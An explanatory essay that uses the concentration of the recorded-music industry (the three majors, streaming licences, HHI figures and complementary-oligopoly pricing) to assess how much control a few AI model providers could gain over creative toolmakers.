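# Recorded-music concentration as a guide to AI providers' control over creative markets

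## How recordings reach listeners and how AI models reach creative tools

Three companies, Universal Music Group, Sony Music and Warner Music Group, hold the rights to most commercially important recordings. The industry calls them the majors; every other label, distributor or self-releasing artist is an independent. Most recorded-music revenue now comes from streaming services such as Spotify and Apple Music, which license recordings and play them to listeners on demand.

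A few companies likewise develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models and sell access to them. These frontier providers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their customers include toolmakers, companies that build a product such as a video editor or a coding assistant on top of a model.

Regulators, courts and economists have gathered a good deal of evidence about who holds power in the music market and why. Evidence about AI is thinner and dates quickly. The music market may help predict how much control a few AI providers could gain over creative work, but that depends on how each market runs, starting with who sells what to whom.

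### One song

When a singer writes and records a song, UK law attaches separate copyrights to the song itself (the music and the words) and to that recording of it. The industry calls the first publishing rights and the second recording rights, or master rights. Publishing rights last for the writer's lifetime plus 70 years. Recording rights in a released track last 70 years from its release. They initially belong to whoever arranged the recording, which can be a label or the singer herself.

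She then has to get the track to listeners. The Competition and Markets Authority, in *Music and streaming* (2022), a study by the UK's competition regulator, listed five ways to do it:

- sign with a major
- sign with an independent label, such as Domino
- hire an "artist services" company, which sells marketing and distribution but usually leaves her the copyright
- upload the track through a do-it-yourself distributor, such as DistroKid or TuneCore
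- put together a manager and a team of her own, and arrange distribution separately.

A traditional label pays the artist an advance, funds the recording and promotes it. In return it keeps most of the revenue and sometimes the copyright. A do-it-yourself distributor typically charges a fixed fee, passes on everything the track earns and risks none of its own money on the artist. Majors and independents overlap because each major also owns businesses that distribute other labels' music, so an independent record can reach Spotify through a company that Sony owns.

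The streaming service needs both kinds of rights before it can play the track, and it usually negotiates for them separately. It negotiates recording rights directly with each major, and with many smaller labels through Merlin, which bargains on their behalf. It negotiates song rights with publishers and with collecting societies, which license songs and collect royalties for large numbers of writers. The main services have all come to offer nearly everything (the full-catalogue model), so our singer's track sits alongside tens of millions of others. A listener finds it by searching, or on a playlist, or because the app plays it next.

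Money from subscriptions and advertising goes to the streaming service, which keeps a share and divides the rest among rights holders, mostly according to how often people play their music. The Competition and Markets Authority estimates that of every £10 of UK streaming revenue in 2021, the services kept about £3.20, record companies kept about £3.70, and artists, publishers and songwriters shared the remaining £3.10. If our singer signed a traditional deal, her label first uses her royalties to recover the advance and the recording costs, so she may wait years for any further payment.

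### From six majors to three

In 1998 there were six majors: Universal, PolyGram, Sony, Warner, EMI and BMG, the music arm of the German media group Bertelsmann. That year Seagram, the Canadian drinks company that then owned Universal, bought PolyGram. Sony and Bertelsmann merged their recording businesses in 2004, and the German broadcaster DW reported at the time that the deal would reduce the number of majors from five to four. Sony bought out Bertelsmann four years later, for less than €1 billion according to DW's *Sony Completes Deal to Buy Out Bertelsmann* (2008).

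Universal's purchase of EMI's recordings in 2012 reduced the number of major record companies to three. The European Commission, in *Mergers* (2012), approved the deal only after Universal promised to sell EMI's Parlophone label and other assets. It was concerned that Universal would otherwise be able to "significantly worsen the licensing terms" it offered to digital music platforms. The European Commission (2013) then cleared the sale of the Parlophone business to Warner's owner, Access Industries. Sony and Mubadala, an investment fund from the United Arab Emirates, bought EMI's publishing arm in a deal that the European Commission (2012) approved separately. Recording and publishing rights that start with one company can end up with different owners.

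There are still three majors, but they have kept buying independents. Astor (2026), in *Les majors de la musique font leur marché chez les indés*, describes how Universal took full control of PIAS, a leading European independent, in October 2024, having held 49% since 2022. The UK regulator had listed PIAS among the artist-services companies that give artists a route to market. Ownership at the top may also change. Joux (2026), in *Musique : mouvements stratégiques à l'ère de l'IA*, discusses an offer for Universal from the investor Bill Ackman and a merger of BMG with Concord, another independent.

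### One request

Suppose a film-maker types an instruction into an editing program to cut an interview to ninety seconds and write captions for it. The program adds its own instructions and a transcript of the footage, then sends everything over the internet to an AI provider's servers. The model there chooses which passages to keep and drafts the captions. The program receives the result, makes the cuts and shows them on screen. The film-maker pays the toolmaker, typically by subscription, and the toolmaker pays the provider, typically by the amount of use.

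The provider in this chain owns the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Under hosted access, the arrangement just described, the provider keeps the weights on servers it controls and the toolmaker gets only the results. The developer of an open-weight model instead publishes the weights, and the toolmaker downloads and adapts them. The developer never sees the film-maker's request, because it goes to machines that the toolmaker owns or rents.

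*Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides the AI industry into three layers: infrastructure (mainly computing power), models and applications. Some companies work in all three. Google runs data centres, trains models, makes applications and controls Android, the operating system on many phones. Anthropic trains models and sells its own chatbot but, as of 2025, relied largely on other companies' computers. OpenAI built ChatGPT on its own models and also sells access to those models to independent developers, some of whom are probably building competing products.

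A streaming service delivers the recording the singer made, and a listener who asks for that song will not accept another. An AI model, by contrast, produces something new for each request, and a film-maker who needs captions mostly wants good ones, whatever produced them.

### Where an AI provider fits

There are two plausible ways to lay one chain over the other, and they give the AI provider quite different kinds of power.

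| Place in the chain | Recorded music | AI provider as a major | AI provider as a streaming service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies the input | Major | AI provider | Toolmakers and creators |
| Reaches the customer | Streaming service | Toolmaker | AI provider |
| Pays at the end | Listener | User of the tool | User of the provider's own app |

If the provider is like a major, its power comes from owning something that others need and cannot make cheaply, and the toolmaker is in Spotify's position. The Competition and Markets Authority found that the majors' contracts usually specify the free version of a streaming service in detail, including the maximum sound quality, how many tracks a listener can skip, and the minimum number of advertising interruptions per hour (typically six). An AI provider similarly sets terms of use that shape what a toolmaker can build.

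The comparison is inexact in two ways. First, a major's catalogue consists of many separate copyrighted works that no rival can reproduce however much it spends, whereas a rival with enough money can train another model for the same job. Second, the majors do not run the leading streaming services. They took stakes in Spotify around its launch, initially of roughly 5%, and Warner has since sold all of its shares; all three majors deny any undue influence over how Spotify operates. A major that withholds its music from a service gives up royalties and has no big service of its own for the listeners to move to. An AI provider that withholds its model from a creative tool might gain that tool's users if it has its own application, which makes withholding more attractive.

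If the provider is like a streaming service, its power comes from having the audience. Toolmakers want to reach the people who already use its assistant, phones or office software, and the provider decides how and on what terms they can. Corrigan argues that distribution is a chokepoint in its own right, because even a very good product will struggle if it cannot reach users. This comparison is also imperfect, because an AI provider can often build its own version of an outside tool or have its model do the job directly, whereas Spotify cannot easily replace the songs it carries.

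The same AI company can resemble both a record label and a streaming service. A toolmaker that rents a model from OpenAI is in roughly the same position as Spotify when it licenses music from Universal. If that toolmaker also wants to reach people through ChatGPT, its position is closer to that of an independent label seeking prominent placement on Spotify. It therefore makes more sense to choose a comparison for each transaction than for OpenAI as a whole.

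### Who pays the creator, and whom the creator pays

A singer is a supplier to a music company, giving it rights in return for royalties. A film-maker is a customer of an AI provider, paying it indirectly through the company that makes the creative tool. A powerful company can hurt suppliers by underpaying them and customers by overcharging them. Even solid evidence that the majors underpay artists would therefore not show, on its own, that AI providers can overcharge film-makers.

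The relationship between a major label and a streaming service is the closer parallel to AI. In both cases, the owner of an input collects money from a company that builds a product on it. Evidence about licence fees is therefore likely to apply to AI more easily than evidence about artists' royalties.

The contrast has exceptions on both sides. Do-it-yourself distributors charge musicians a fee, much as a software company would. And many rights holders think AI providers should pay them, since models learn from existing work. Two of the majors' publishing arms sued Anthropic in August 2026, alleging theft of intellectual property on an enormous scale, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell sue Anthropic in multi-billion dollar lawsuit* (2026). If such claims succeed, AI providers will also pay creators, and will look more like streaming services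 that have to license their material.

### What "controlling access" can mean

People worry about different kinds of control over creative markets, the most direct of which is shutting someone out. Competition lawyers call it a refusal to deal when a supplier will not sell to a particular customer, often a competitor. Corrigan warns that a model provider could cut off a toolmaker whose application rivals its own. Present-day music is a limited guide to this risk, because the main services carry nearly everything and almost anyone can get a track onto them. In 2021, people were adding around 60,000 tracks a day to Spotify.

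A supplier can also keep selling but worsen the price and terms, as the European Commission feared Universal would in 2012. According to Corrigan, AI providers could raise prices, change their conditions, bundle models with other products or make toolmakers hand over data. His closest real example is from web search, where Microsoft raised the price of access to its Bing search service shortly after announcing that it would build OpenAI's models into Bing. DuckDuckGo, a competitor that relied on Bing, was about to release its own AI search product. The timing does not prove a motive, but the case shows that a supplier can raise prices for customers it competes with.

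Streaming services also influence which artists get noticed. A singer can be on every service and still have no listeners. The Competition and Markets Authority found that about 20% of UK streams in 2021 came from playlists that the services provided, and another 11% from autoplay and radio-style stations. Playlists made by listeners and other outside curators accounted for 42%, so the services' influence has limits, although people often fill their own playlists with songs that a service first suggested. The nearest equivalent in AI is probably the choice of default model. Google made Gemini the default assistant on its Pixel phones, and Microsoft put OpenAI's models into its office software.

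In music, the major labels have more say over licence terms, while the streaming services have more say over which recordings get attention. An AI provider that rents out its model and also runs a popular application could have both kinds of influence.

### What music would have to show

Recorded music and AI both have a few big companies, but this similarity predicts very little. In *Statement of Bureau of Competition Director Richard A. Feinstein*, Feinstein (2012) explained that the US Federal Trade Commission allowed Universal's merger with EMI without conditions partly because each leading streaming service had to carry every major label to compete. For a streaming service, the two companies' catalogues were closer to complements, which a buyer needs together, than to substitutes, of which one will do. Universal and EMI were therefore not competing very directly for the service's business.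 A merger that reduced four sellers to three would affect competition differently if buyers needed only one of them.

Evidence from music is useful for predicting AI providers' power only if it identifies a specific power, such as the ability to keep licence fees high, shows it at work in real contracts or prices, and traces it to a condition that can be checked in other markets. If the majors' hold over fees depends on every service needing all three of them, the question for AI is whether a toolmaker needs several particular providers at once or can get by with any one of them. If it depends on services being unable to shift listeners towards cheaper music, the question is whether toolmakers can send requests to cheaper models. If the condition holds in AI, the prediction carries over for that one power. Otherwise, the music evidence doesn't settle the point, and AI providers may still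 have power from sources that record companies lack, such as running the product on their own servers.

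## How concentrated the two markets are

A company's market share is its percentage of everything sold in a market. Economists often summarize the shares in a market with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which is the sum of the squared percentages. A market with one seller scores 100², or 10,000, and a market with a hundred equal sellers scores 100. Squaring gives large companies extra weight. A market with four equal sellers scores 2,500, but one split 70, 10, 10 and 10 scores 5,200. Small sellers have little effect on the score, so not knowing who holds the last 10% of a market can't change it by more than 100 points.

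Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated when its HHI is above 1,800. Both markets exceed that threshold on commonly quoted figures, which are roughly 2,350 for new music in the United States and 2,770 for AI models sold to businesses. Both figures depend heavily on the choice of what to count.

### Recorded music

The American shares come from the trade magazine Billboard, which uses data from Luminate. Luminate tracks sales and streams and, according to its *2025 Year-End Music Report* (2026), has supplied Billboard's chart data for over 30 years. The shares measure consumption, with streams converted into an equivalent number of albums. "New" music means anything released in the previous 18 months.

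MIDiA Research estimates in *Global Recorded Music Revenues Reach $36.2 Billion in 2024 Amid Slower Growth* (2025) that Universal earned $10.5 billion of that global revenue, or 29%, and Sony earned 21.7%. Labels outside the three majors had 29.7%, and self-releasing artists had $2.0 billion, or about 5.5%. That leaves around 14% for Warner, the third major.

| What is counted | Universal | Sony | Warner | HHI from these three |
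|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, new music, 2025 | 37.5% | 25.9% | 16.4% | 2,350 |
| US, all music, 2025 | 39.0% | 27.5% | 18.9% | 2,630 |
| US, music older than 18 months, 2025 | 39.4% | 28.0% | 19.6% | 2,720 |
| World, all revenue, 2024 | 29.0% | 21.7% | about 14% | 1,510 |

The nearly 13,000 labels outside the majors worldwide add very little to the last column. Even if ten equal companies held those labels' entire 29.7% share, the HHI would rise by only 88 points.

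A streaming service has to license old recordings as well as new ones, so the all-music row describes its American suppliers better than the more commonly quoted new-music row. New-music shares also vary with the release schedule. Taylor Swift's *The Life of a Showgirl* came out in October 2025 and still made up 2.49% of that year's new-music consumption, all of it credited to Universal. By mid-2026 Universal's share had fallen to 32.44% and Sony's had risen to 27.41%, according to Soap Central's *Who owns Republic Records?* (2026), which takes its figures from Billboard. Universal's five-point drop would by itself lower the HHI by about 350 points.

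The world score is lower mainly because the majors are much weaker in some regions. MIDiA Research's *The music business is becoming a fandom business* describes them as dominant in North America and Europe but "little more than bit-part players" in its Rest of World group, which includes the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. The global figure averages these very different markets, but a service launching in the United States has to deal with the American market.

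MIDiA reports that labels outside the majors gained share of total revenue in 2025 but lost share when it excluded merchandise, concerts and branding. Whether the majors' position got stronger or weaker that year therefore depends on whether income from those sources counts as recorded-music revenue.

### Why one year has two totals

MIDiA Research's *Global recorded music revenues up 9.4% in 2025* puts the world total at $39.5 billion. The industry's trade body, IFPI, puts it at $31.7 billion, as reported in Music Business Worldwide's *Global recorded music revenues hit $31.7B in 2025, up 6.4% YoY* (2026). Most of the $7.8 billion gap exists because the two define the total differently.

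IFPI counts wholesale revenue from recordings, meaning the money that reaches labels, distributors and artists. Its *Global Music Report 2026* (2026) breaks this into streaming (just over $22 billion), physical formats such as vinyl and CDs ($5.3 billion), public performance and broadcasting ($2.9 billion), use in films, games and advertising ($641 million), and downloads, which make up most of the small remainder.

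MIDiA also counts expanded rights, which are the labels' cut of an artist's merchandise, touring and brand deals. In 2024 its total was $36.2 billion with expanded rights and $32.1 billion without, a difference of about $4.1 billion. Expanded rights grew by 21.5% in 2025 to about $5 billion, which is nearly two-thirds of the gap between MIDiA's total and IFPI's. Two other differences probably explain some of the rest. Billboard's *Why Are IFPI's 2023 Revenue Figures So Far Apart?* (2024), which compared an earlier year's totals, notes that MIDiA includes libraries of background music that video-makers and advertisers license, and that it pays more attention to artists who release their own work.

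Both totals are valid, but they suit different questions. Including expanded rights helps show how much of an artist's income passes through a label. Those rights don't affect what Spotify pays for a licence, so IFPI's definition, which excludes them, is better here. On MIDiA's 2024 figures, removing expanded rights lowers the non-major labels' share slightly, from 29.7% to about 28%, because a few large Asian companies in that group earn so much from merchandise and concerts.

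### Owner or distributor

The choice of who gets credit for an independent record that a major distributes makes a bigger difference. Mulligan and Cirisano describe the two conventions in *State of the independent music economy*. The distribution basis counts the record towards the major's share, while the ownership basis counts it towards the share of the label that owns or controls the recording. The distribution basis is more common, and the American rows in the table use it.

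In the United States, measuring by ownership instead of distribution raises the independents' share of new music in 2025 from 20% to more than 38%, leaving the three majors with about 62%. If each major's share fell in proportion, the HHI would drop from 2,350 to about 1,400, which is no longer highly concentrated under the 2023 guidelines. The worldwide pattern is similar. *State of the independent music economy* (Mulligan, 2024) found that non-majors had 34.2% of the 2023 market by distribution and 46.7% by ownership. Applying the same proportional cut to the 2024 shares in the table would lower the worldwide HHI from 1,510 to about 1,000.

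Whether American recorded music is highly concentrated depends on whether market share is measured by ownership or by distribution. Ownership is the more useful measure for a singer looking for a label, and there are plenty of independents. Distribution is more useful for a streaming service negotiating licences, because the majors' distribution arms can include independent labels' recordings in the majors' own deals. Distribution is therefore the right measure to compare with AI, where the concern is also what a supplier can demand from the company that builds a product on its input.

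### Shares of listening

Spotify publishes the percentage of all music streams, rather than revenue, that comes from the majors (including the independents they distribute) and Merlin, which negotiates for many independent labels. That share fell from 87% in 2017 to 71% in 2024, according to Music Business Worldwide's *The Empire Strikes Back* (2026). A page hosted by Towson University gives 85% for 2018 and 78% for 2020. In 2025 the share rose to 72%, its first increase since Spotify became a public company.

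The long decline is evidence that listening has spread out. Much of the growth went to artists well below the top of the charts who reach Spotify through DistroKid, TuneCore and similar distributors. The one-point recovery is harder to interpret. Universal finished buying the independent company PIAS in late 2024, and two large distributors, Too Lost and OneRPM, now appear to license their music to Spotify through Merlin. Changes like these can raise the combined share even if listening habits stay the same.

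We can't calculate an HHI from this figure because Spotify doesn't split it between the four organisations. The figure also counts every stream equally, but losing the most popular songs would probably affect a service more than losing the same number of streams spread across a million obscure tracks. The majors represented all ten of Spotify's biggest songs in 2025.

### AI models

The AI score of 2,770 rests on one set of estimates. *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Anthropic had 40% of business spending on language models at the end of 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Squaring those shares and adding them gives 1,600 + 729 + 441 = 2,770. The remaining 12% belongs to Meta, Cohere, Mistral and many smaller developers, and could add at most 144 points.

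The estimates come from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. It surveyed 495 people who make decisions about AI at US companies and asked how much of their AI work ran on each model. It then weighted the answers by the scale of each business and compared the results with published financial figures. The method is sensible, but the results depend a lot on who is in the sample. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, from the venture capital firm a16z, puts OpenAI's share of business spending at about 56%, double Menlo's estimate. On that figure, OpenAI alone contributes more than 3,100 points. The two surveys put different companies in the lead, but both show a concentrated market.

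*What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026), a commentary from the US think tank Brookings, calls the market for AI models an oligopoly, meaning a market with a few dominant sellers. Its market shares come from Menlo, so it doesn't independently confirm them. It also applies them too widely, saying the three companies controlled almost 90% of a $37 billion market. Menlo's 88% covers only paid access to models, which Menlo values at $12.5 billion. The $37 billion also includes AI applications, which account for more than half of it, and infrastructure such as systems for training models.

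The overall size of the market is also uncertain. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* found that four widely cited figures for 2025 differed by a factor of 40. Menlo's figure covers the United States, whereas the sales that AI companies disclose total $100 billion to $135 billion worldwide.

These figures largely leave out consumers. A film-maker who pays for ChatGPT with her own card doesn't appear in a survey of corporate technology buyers. Creative work is also a tiny part of what Menlo measured, with creator tools accounting for $360 million of the $19 billion that businesses spent on AI applications, compared with $4 billion for coding. Anthropic's lead depends heavily on coding, where Menlo puts its share at 54% and OpenAI's at 21%. There is no good reason to expect the same shares among companies that make editing or design software.

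The AI shares also move much faster than the music shares. In 2023 OpenAI had 50%, Anthropic 12% and Google 7%, which gives an HHI of at least 2,690. Two years later the HHI was nearly the same, but OpenAI had lost almost half its share and Anthropic had overtaken it. Between those dates, *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (Tully, Das and colleagues, 2025) put the top three at 32%, 25% and 20%, which with Meta's 9% gives an HHI of about 2,130. (That report measured usage and the later figures measured spending, which may explain some of the rise in HHI between them.) None of the three majors' shares of all US music moved by more than half a percentage point between 2024 and 2025. An HHI measures concentration at one point in time, so it doesn't show how quickly shares change, and a customer's position is rather different when the leader can lose half its share in two years.

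As in recorded music, the concentration score for AI depends on which company is credited with a sale. Brookings cites an estimate that three coding tools, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Anthropic's Claude Code, have roughly equal shares and together hold over 70% of the market. If they are counted as separate sellers with a combined 70%, they contribute about 1,630 points to the score. But Brookings describes Cursor as built largely on Anthropic's models. Crediting Cursor's sales to its main model supplier, as the distribution basis credits an independent record to a major, would give Anthropic about 47% of the market and raise their contribution to roughly 2,700 points.

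### Use that revenue shares miss

When a toolmaker downloads an open-weight model and runs it on rented computers, it pays rent for the computers but may pay the model's developer nothing. Menlo's spending total excludes that rent. Its market shares start from reported workloads, so they include some open-weight use (11% of the business market in 2025). But Menlo then converts those workloads into approximate dollars, which tends to shrink the share of cheap or free use.

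A made-up example shows how much the choice of measure can matter. Suppose toolmakers send 60 requests to three paid providers, 20 to each at the same price, and run another 40 on a free model. Each provider has a third of the revenue, which gives an HHI of 3,333. Each has 20% of the requests, so together they contribute 1,200 to an HHI based on requests. The free model's 40% adds 1,600 if its developer counts as a seller. But it arguably should add nothing if the aim is to measure control, because the developer can't raise the price of copies that other people already hold.

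The gap is probably widest among small companies. Menlo found that Chinese open-weight models had only 1% of the large-business market but were spreading quickly among start-ups and independent developers. Airbnb relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for features its customers use, and Cursor built an in-house model on it. A start-up making a video tool may well have more in common with these companies than with a bank. If so, the 2,770 figure overstates how concentrated its options are, by an amount that depends on whether the free models are good enough for the job.

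### From concentration to conduct

If the scores were exact, many economists would once have inferred that sellers in a market at 2,700 can charge more than sellers in a market at 1,000. The structure-conduct-performance approach, which Edward Mason and Joe Bain developed at Harvard from the 1930s onwards, held that a market's structure (how many sellers, how hard it is to enter) shapes how companies behave, and that their behaviour determines prices and profits. In 1951 Bain compared 42 American manufacturing industries and found higher average profits in those where the eight largest firms made more than 70% of the output.

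There is a model in which the link is exact. Several companies sell an identical product, and each decides how much to produce while taking the others' output as given. Producing more pushes down the price of everything a company already sells, so a company with a large share has more reason to hold back. For each company the profit-maximising choice works out as

(price − cost of one more unit) ÷ price = market share ÷ *e*

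where *e* is the percentage by which total sales fall when the price rises by 1%. Averaging this over the companies, weighted by their shares, gives an average margin of HHI ÷ (10,000 × *e*). With an HHI of 2,770, the average margin is about 28% of the price if *e* is 1 and about 14% if *e* is 2.

Even where the formula holds, the HHI means little unless we know how readily buyers stop buying when prices rise. The formula also fails if its assumptions change. If two companies sell identical products and compete by undercutting each other, they can drive the price down to cost even with an HHI of 5,000. If buyers need every seller's product at once, a merger raises the HHI but can lower prices, because the merged company takes into account that a high price for one product reduces sales of the others.

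Harold Demsetz's 1973 paper *Industry Structure, Market Rivalry, and Public Policy* challenged the interpretation of Bain's evidence. He argued that a company that makes something better or cheaper will both grow and earn more, so high concentration and high profits would appear together even if nobody were overcharging. To test this, he reasoned that if companies in concentrated industries were keeping prices up, small firms in those industries should benefit too. In the American data he examined, they didn't. The test isn't decisive, since higher costs might have offset this benefit for small firms, and a company can win its position fairly and exploit it later. But it showed that a correlation between concentration and profit has at least two possible explanations.

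Both explanations are plausible in these markets. Menlo attributes Anthropic's rise largely to better coding models, which is the kind of growth Demsetz had in mind. Universal gained new-music share in 2025 partly because people wanted a Taylor Swift album, but it also grew by buying PolyGram and much of EMI, and a company can grow that way without a better product. The HHI is calculated from market shares alone, so it doesn't show how companies gained them.

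In *On the Misuse of Regressions of Price on the HHI in Merger Review* (2022), Nathan Miller, Steven Berry, Fiona Scott Morton and colleagues went further, arguing that a statistical relationship between price and HHI can't reveal the effect of one on the other, because the same underlying conditions determine both. A remote town may have a single petrol station and expensive petrol because high delivery costs raise the price and keep a second station away. But if an AI provider finds a cheaper way to run its model and halves its price, it will probably take customers from its rivals, so the HHI rises as prices fall. A researcher who compared many such markets could find a positive relationship, a negative one or none, without learning what would happen if two of the sellers merged.

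These economists reject predicting prices directly from the HHI, but none of them thinks concentration is irrelevant. Competition authorities still use the HHI to decide which mergers deserve a closer look, and a market with a hundred equal sellers rarely needs one.

All music in the United States has an HHI of 2,630, and AI models sold to businesses have one of 2,770. The scores are close enough that a slightly different survey could reverse their order, and they don't measure how easily a customer can switch suppliers. The US Federal Trade Commission concluded in 2012 that each leading streaming service needed every major's catalogue. Brookings called AI models an oligopoly, but judged in 2026 that a toolmaker cut off by one provider could go to another. If both are right, a major can ask a high price without worrying much that Spotify will replace it with a rival, while an AI provider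 that did the same would have to worry about losing the customer. Brookings adds that all the leading providers might one day refuse the same customer, in which case having three of them would be little help, even though the HHI would still be 2,770.

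## Why streaming services need all three majors

Spotify's subscribers pay one monthly price and expect to find whatever song they search for. If Spotify dropped Warner because its fees were too high, it couldn't replace the missing songs by licensing more music from Sony, because Sony doesn't own Warner's recordings. For a service that promises to carry everything, each major's catalogue is therefore close to a must-have input, meaning one that the buyer's product fails without and that no rival input can replace.

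Streaming services need music from all three majors, and this is the main source of the majors' power over them. The Competition and Markets Authority concluded in 2022 that a full-catalogue service is very unlikely to replace one major's music with anyone else's, so the majors have little reason to undercut one another.

### The UK evidence

In 2021 the three majors together held the recording rights to 92% of the top 1,000 singles in the UK. They also had about 75% of UK streams, although that may be slightly high because the chart data omit many rarely played tracks. These are combined figures, so they don't prove that a service needs each major. A service could conceivably survive without Warner, which had between 10% and 20% of streams.

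The way services behave is better evidence. All the main ones carry all three majors. Early experiments with exclusive music failed, and services that launched with partial catalogues never grew as large as those with full ones. Amazon's music service for Prime members offered only about two million tracks for a while, but by late 2022 Amazon had expanded it to around 100 million. The services also told the regulator that their range of music was critical. They had an interest in sounding dependent, but the majors agreed that services needed their music.

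A price cut also helps a record company less in streaming than in CD sales. If Universal lowers the wholesale price of a CD, the shop can pass on the discount and sell more copies. A Spotify subscriber pays the same whether she plays Universal's songs or Sony's, so a lower licence fee gives her no reason to change what she plays. Unless Spotify promoted the cheaper music, Universal would probably earn less from the same listening. The majors do compete to sign and promote artists, but this competition doesn't lower licence fees.

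The regulator also compared what each side would lose if talks failed. Suppose Sony and a streaming service can't agree on a new licence, and Sony's music disappears from the service. Most paying subscribers have monthly contracts, so they can start a free trial elsewhere and find the same songs plus Sony's. They may not come back when the dispute ends, because the rival's catalogue is just as complete. Sony loses the royalties from that service, but its music is still on at least six others, where it earns money from the subscribers who switched. Even a temporary breakdown would therefore probably hurt the service more than the major.

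Individual majors disputed parts of this. One argued that majors and streaming services now depend on each other about equally, and the regulator also heard that labels wouldn't really recover lost royalties through other services. Labels said artists would punish any label that kept their music off a big service. The regulator replied that artists usually have long contracts and that a label could compensate them for a short gap. This seems plausible, but it is a prediction made without measuring the effects of an actual breakdown.

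Despite the majors' strong position, the share of UK streaming revenue that services paid to rights holders fell from 73% to 68% between 2017 and 2021, and services appear to negotiate better terms as they grow. The regulator found no evidence of large, lasting excess profits at the majors, though it left Universal out of its analysis of returns on capital because the company's low asset valuations made the results meaningless. It concluded that weak price competition between record companies was inherent in the full-catalogue model and not a substantial cause for concern.

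### Why three sellers can cost more than one

A complementary oligopoly is a market in which a few sellers each control an input that buyers must have. The French mathematician Antoine Cournot's 1838 analysis implies that three such sellers charge more in total than one company would if it owned all three inputs.

In the simplest version, a streaming service needs a licence from each of *n* labels. Supplying a licence costs the labels nothing, and the service passes their fees on to listeners without adding anything. Let *P* be the total of the fees, on a scale where nobody subscribes at a price of 1, and let *Q* be the fraction of potential subscribers who sign up:

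*Q* = 1 − *P*

Each label chooses its own fee, *p*, taking the others' fees as given. Its profit is *p* × *Q*, or *p* × (1 − *p* − the others' fees). A higher fee brings in more from each subscriber but drives some subscribers away, and profit peaks where

1 − 2*p* − the others' fees = 0

which is the same as *p* = 1 − *P*. Every label faces the same problem, so they all charge the same fee and *P* = *np*. Substituting this gives

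*p* = 1/(*n* + 1) and *P* = *n*/(*n* + 1)

| Sellers | Fee each | Total price | Subscriptions | Sellers' combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One owner of everything | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Three, all needed | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Four, all needed | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Three, interchangeable | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the service needs a licence from any one label, so the labels undercut one another until the price falls to their cost, which is zero here.

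Three labels with separate owners charge more in total than a monopolist would. If they split the monopoly price of 0.50 evenly, each charges about 0.167. When one of them raises its fee by 0.05, subscriptions fall from 0.50 to 0.45, but that label's profit still rises by about 0.014. The other two labels lose about 0.017 between them. A single owner would leave the price alone because the loss exceeds the gain, but separate owners ignore each other's losses and keep raising their fees until the total reaches 0.75. At that price, listeners pay more and the labels as a group earn less.

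A merger between must-have sellers can therefore lower the price. When two of the four sellers in the table merge, the total price falls from 0.80 to 0.75, even though the HHI rises from 2,500 to 3,333, a rise that alone would point to a higher price.

The merged company cuts its combined fee from 0.40 to 0.25, and each of the other two responds by raising its own from 0.20 to 0.25. The merging companies' combined profit falls from 0.08 to 0.0625, while listeners and the other labels benefit. The two companies would presumably need some other reason to merge.

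### Where the model is too simple

Labels bargain with each service instead of posting fees in this way. They typically negotiate a percentage of the service's revenue, and often add a minimum payment per subscriber or a guaranteed lump sum. The 0.75 in the table is a fraction of the highest price any listener would pay, so its similarity to the 68% of revenue that UK services paid out is a coincidence.

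Bargaining can produce a similar result, though. Suppose a service has £100 left after its other costs, but would have nothing if any label refused to deal with it. If the service splits the gain from each deal equally with the label, three labels get £25 each and the service keeps £25. A single owner of all three catalogues would get £50. Separate owners still raise the total bill, from £50 to £75, because each can leave the service with nothing. But here the money comes out of the service's margin, so listeners don't necessarily pay more.

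A bigger problem for the model is that streaming services depend on some labels more than others. If every catalogue were truly indispensable, Warner could demand as much as Universal, even though its share of US listening is less than half of Universal's. In practice, services mostly pay labels according to their share of streams. They hardly need the smallest labels, and the majors typically get better terms than independents do.

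Unequal dependence also changes how a merger affects the labels' bargaining position. Suppose a service would lose 50% of its subscribers without label A and 10% without label B. If losing both labels would cause it to lose 55%, a merger weakens their position, because the separate losses they could threaten add up to 60%. If losing both would cause it to lose 80%, a merger strengthens their position, because the service can no longer use one label as a partial replacement for the other.

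This may help explain why American and European regulators reached different decisions on Universal's purchase of EMI in 2012.

### How American judges used the idea

A US case about internet radio tested the theory thoroughly and in public. US law lets services that pick the songs for their listeners, such as Pandora's radio channels, play recordings at a standard rate without asking each label. On-demand services such as Spotify must negotiate with the labels. The Copyright Royalty Board, a panel of three judges, sets the radio rate every five years by estimating what a willing buyer and a willing seller would agree on.

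The Copyright Royalty Board's *Determination of Royalty Rates and Terms for Ephemeral Recording and Webcasting* (2016), which lawyers call Web IV, covered 2016 to 2020. SoundExchange, which collects these royalties for record companies and artists, wanted the judges to start from labels' deals with on-demand services. After an adjustment because radio listeners can't choose their songs, this gave a rate of $0.0025 per play for 2016.

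Economists for the radio services objected that the on-demand fees were themselves too high. Carl Shapiro, who testified for Pandora, said that an on-demand service must have every major's music to be commercially viable, so there was no real choice of supplier. The majors' own executives gave evidence that supported this:

- Sony's witness said the company had never cut its price in response to a competitor's proposal or to get more plays.
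- Universal's witness said it had never lowered a proposed rate after learning that another major was offering less.
- Warner's witness said it had never offered an on-demand service a lower rate in return for more plays.

The radio services also argued against SoundExchange using a claim Universal had made to the Federal Trade Commission when seeking approval to buy EMI. Universal had said the merger would lower prices because the two catalogues were complements. Michael Katz, an economist for the broadcasters, pointed out that a company expects to gain from lowering its price only if the price is above the level that maximizes its profit. He inferred that Universal and EMI had been worried about charging more than a monopolist would. Daniel Rubinfeld, the economist behind SoundExchange's proposed rate, had advised Universal and EMI on that merger.

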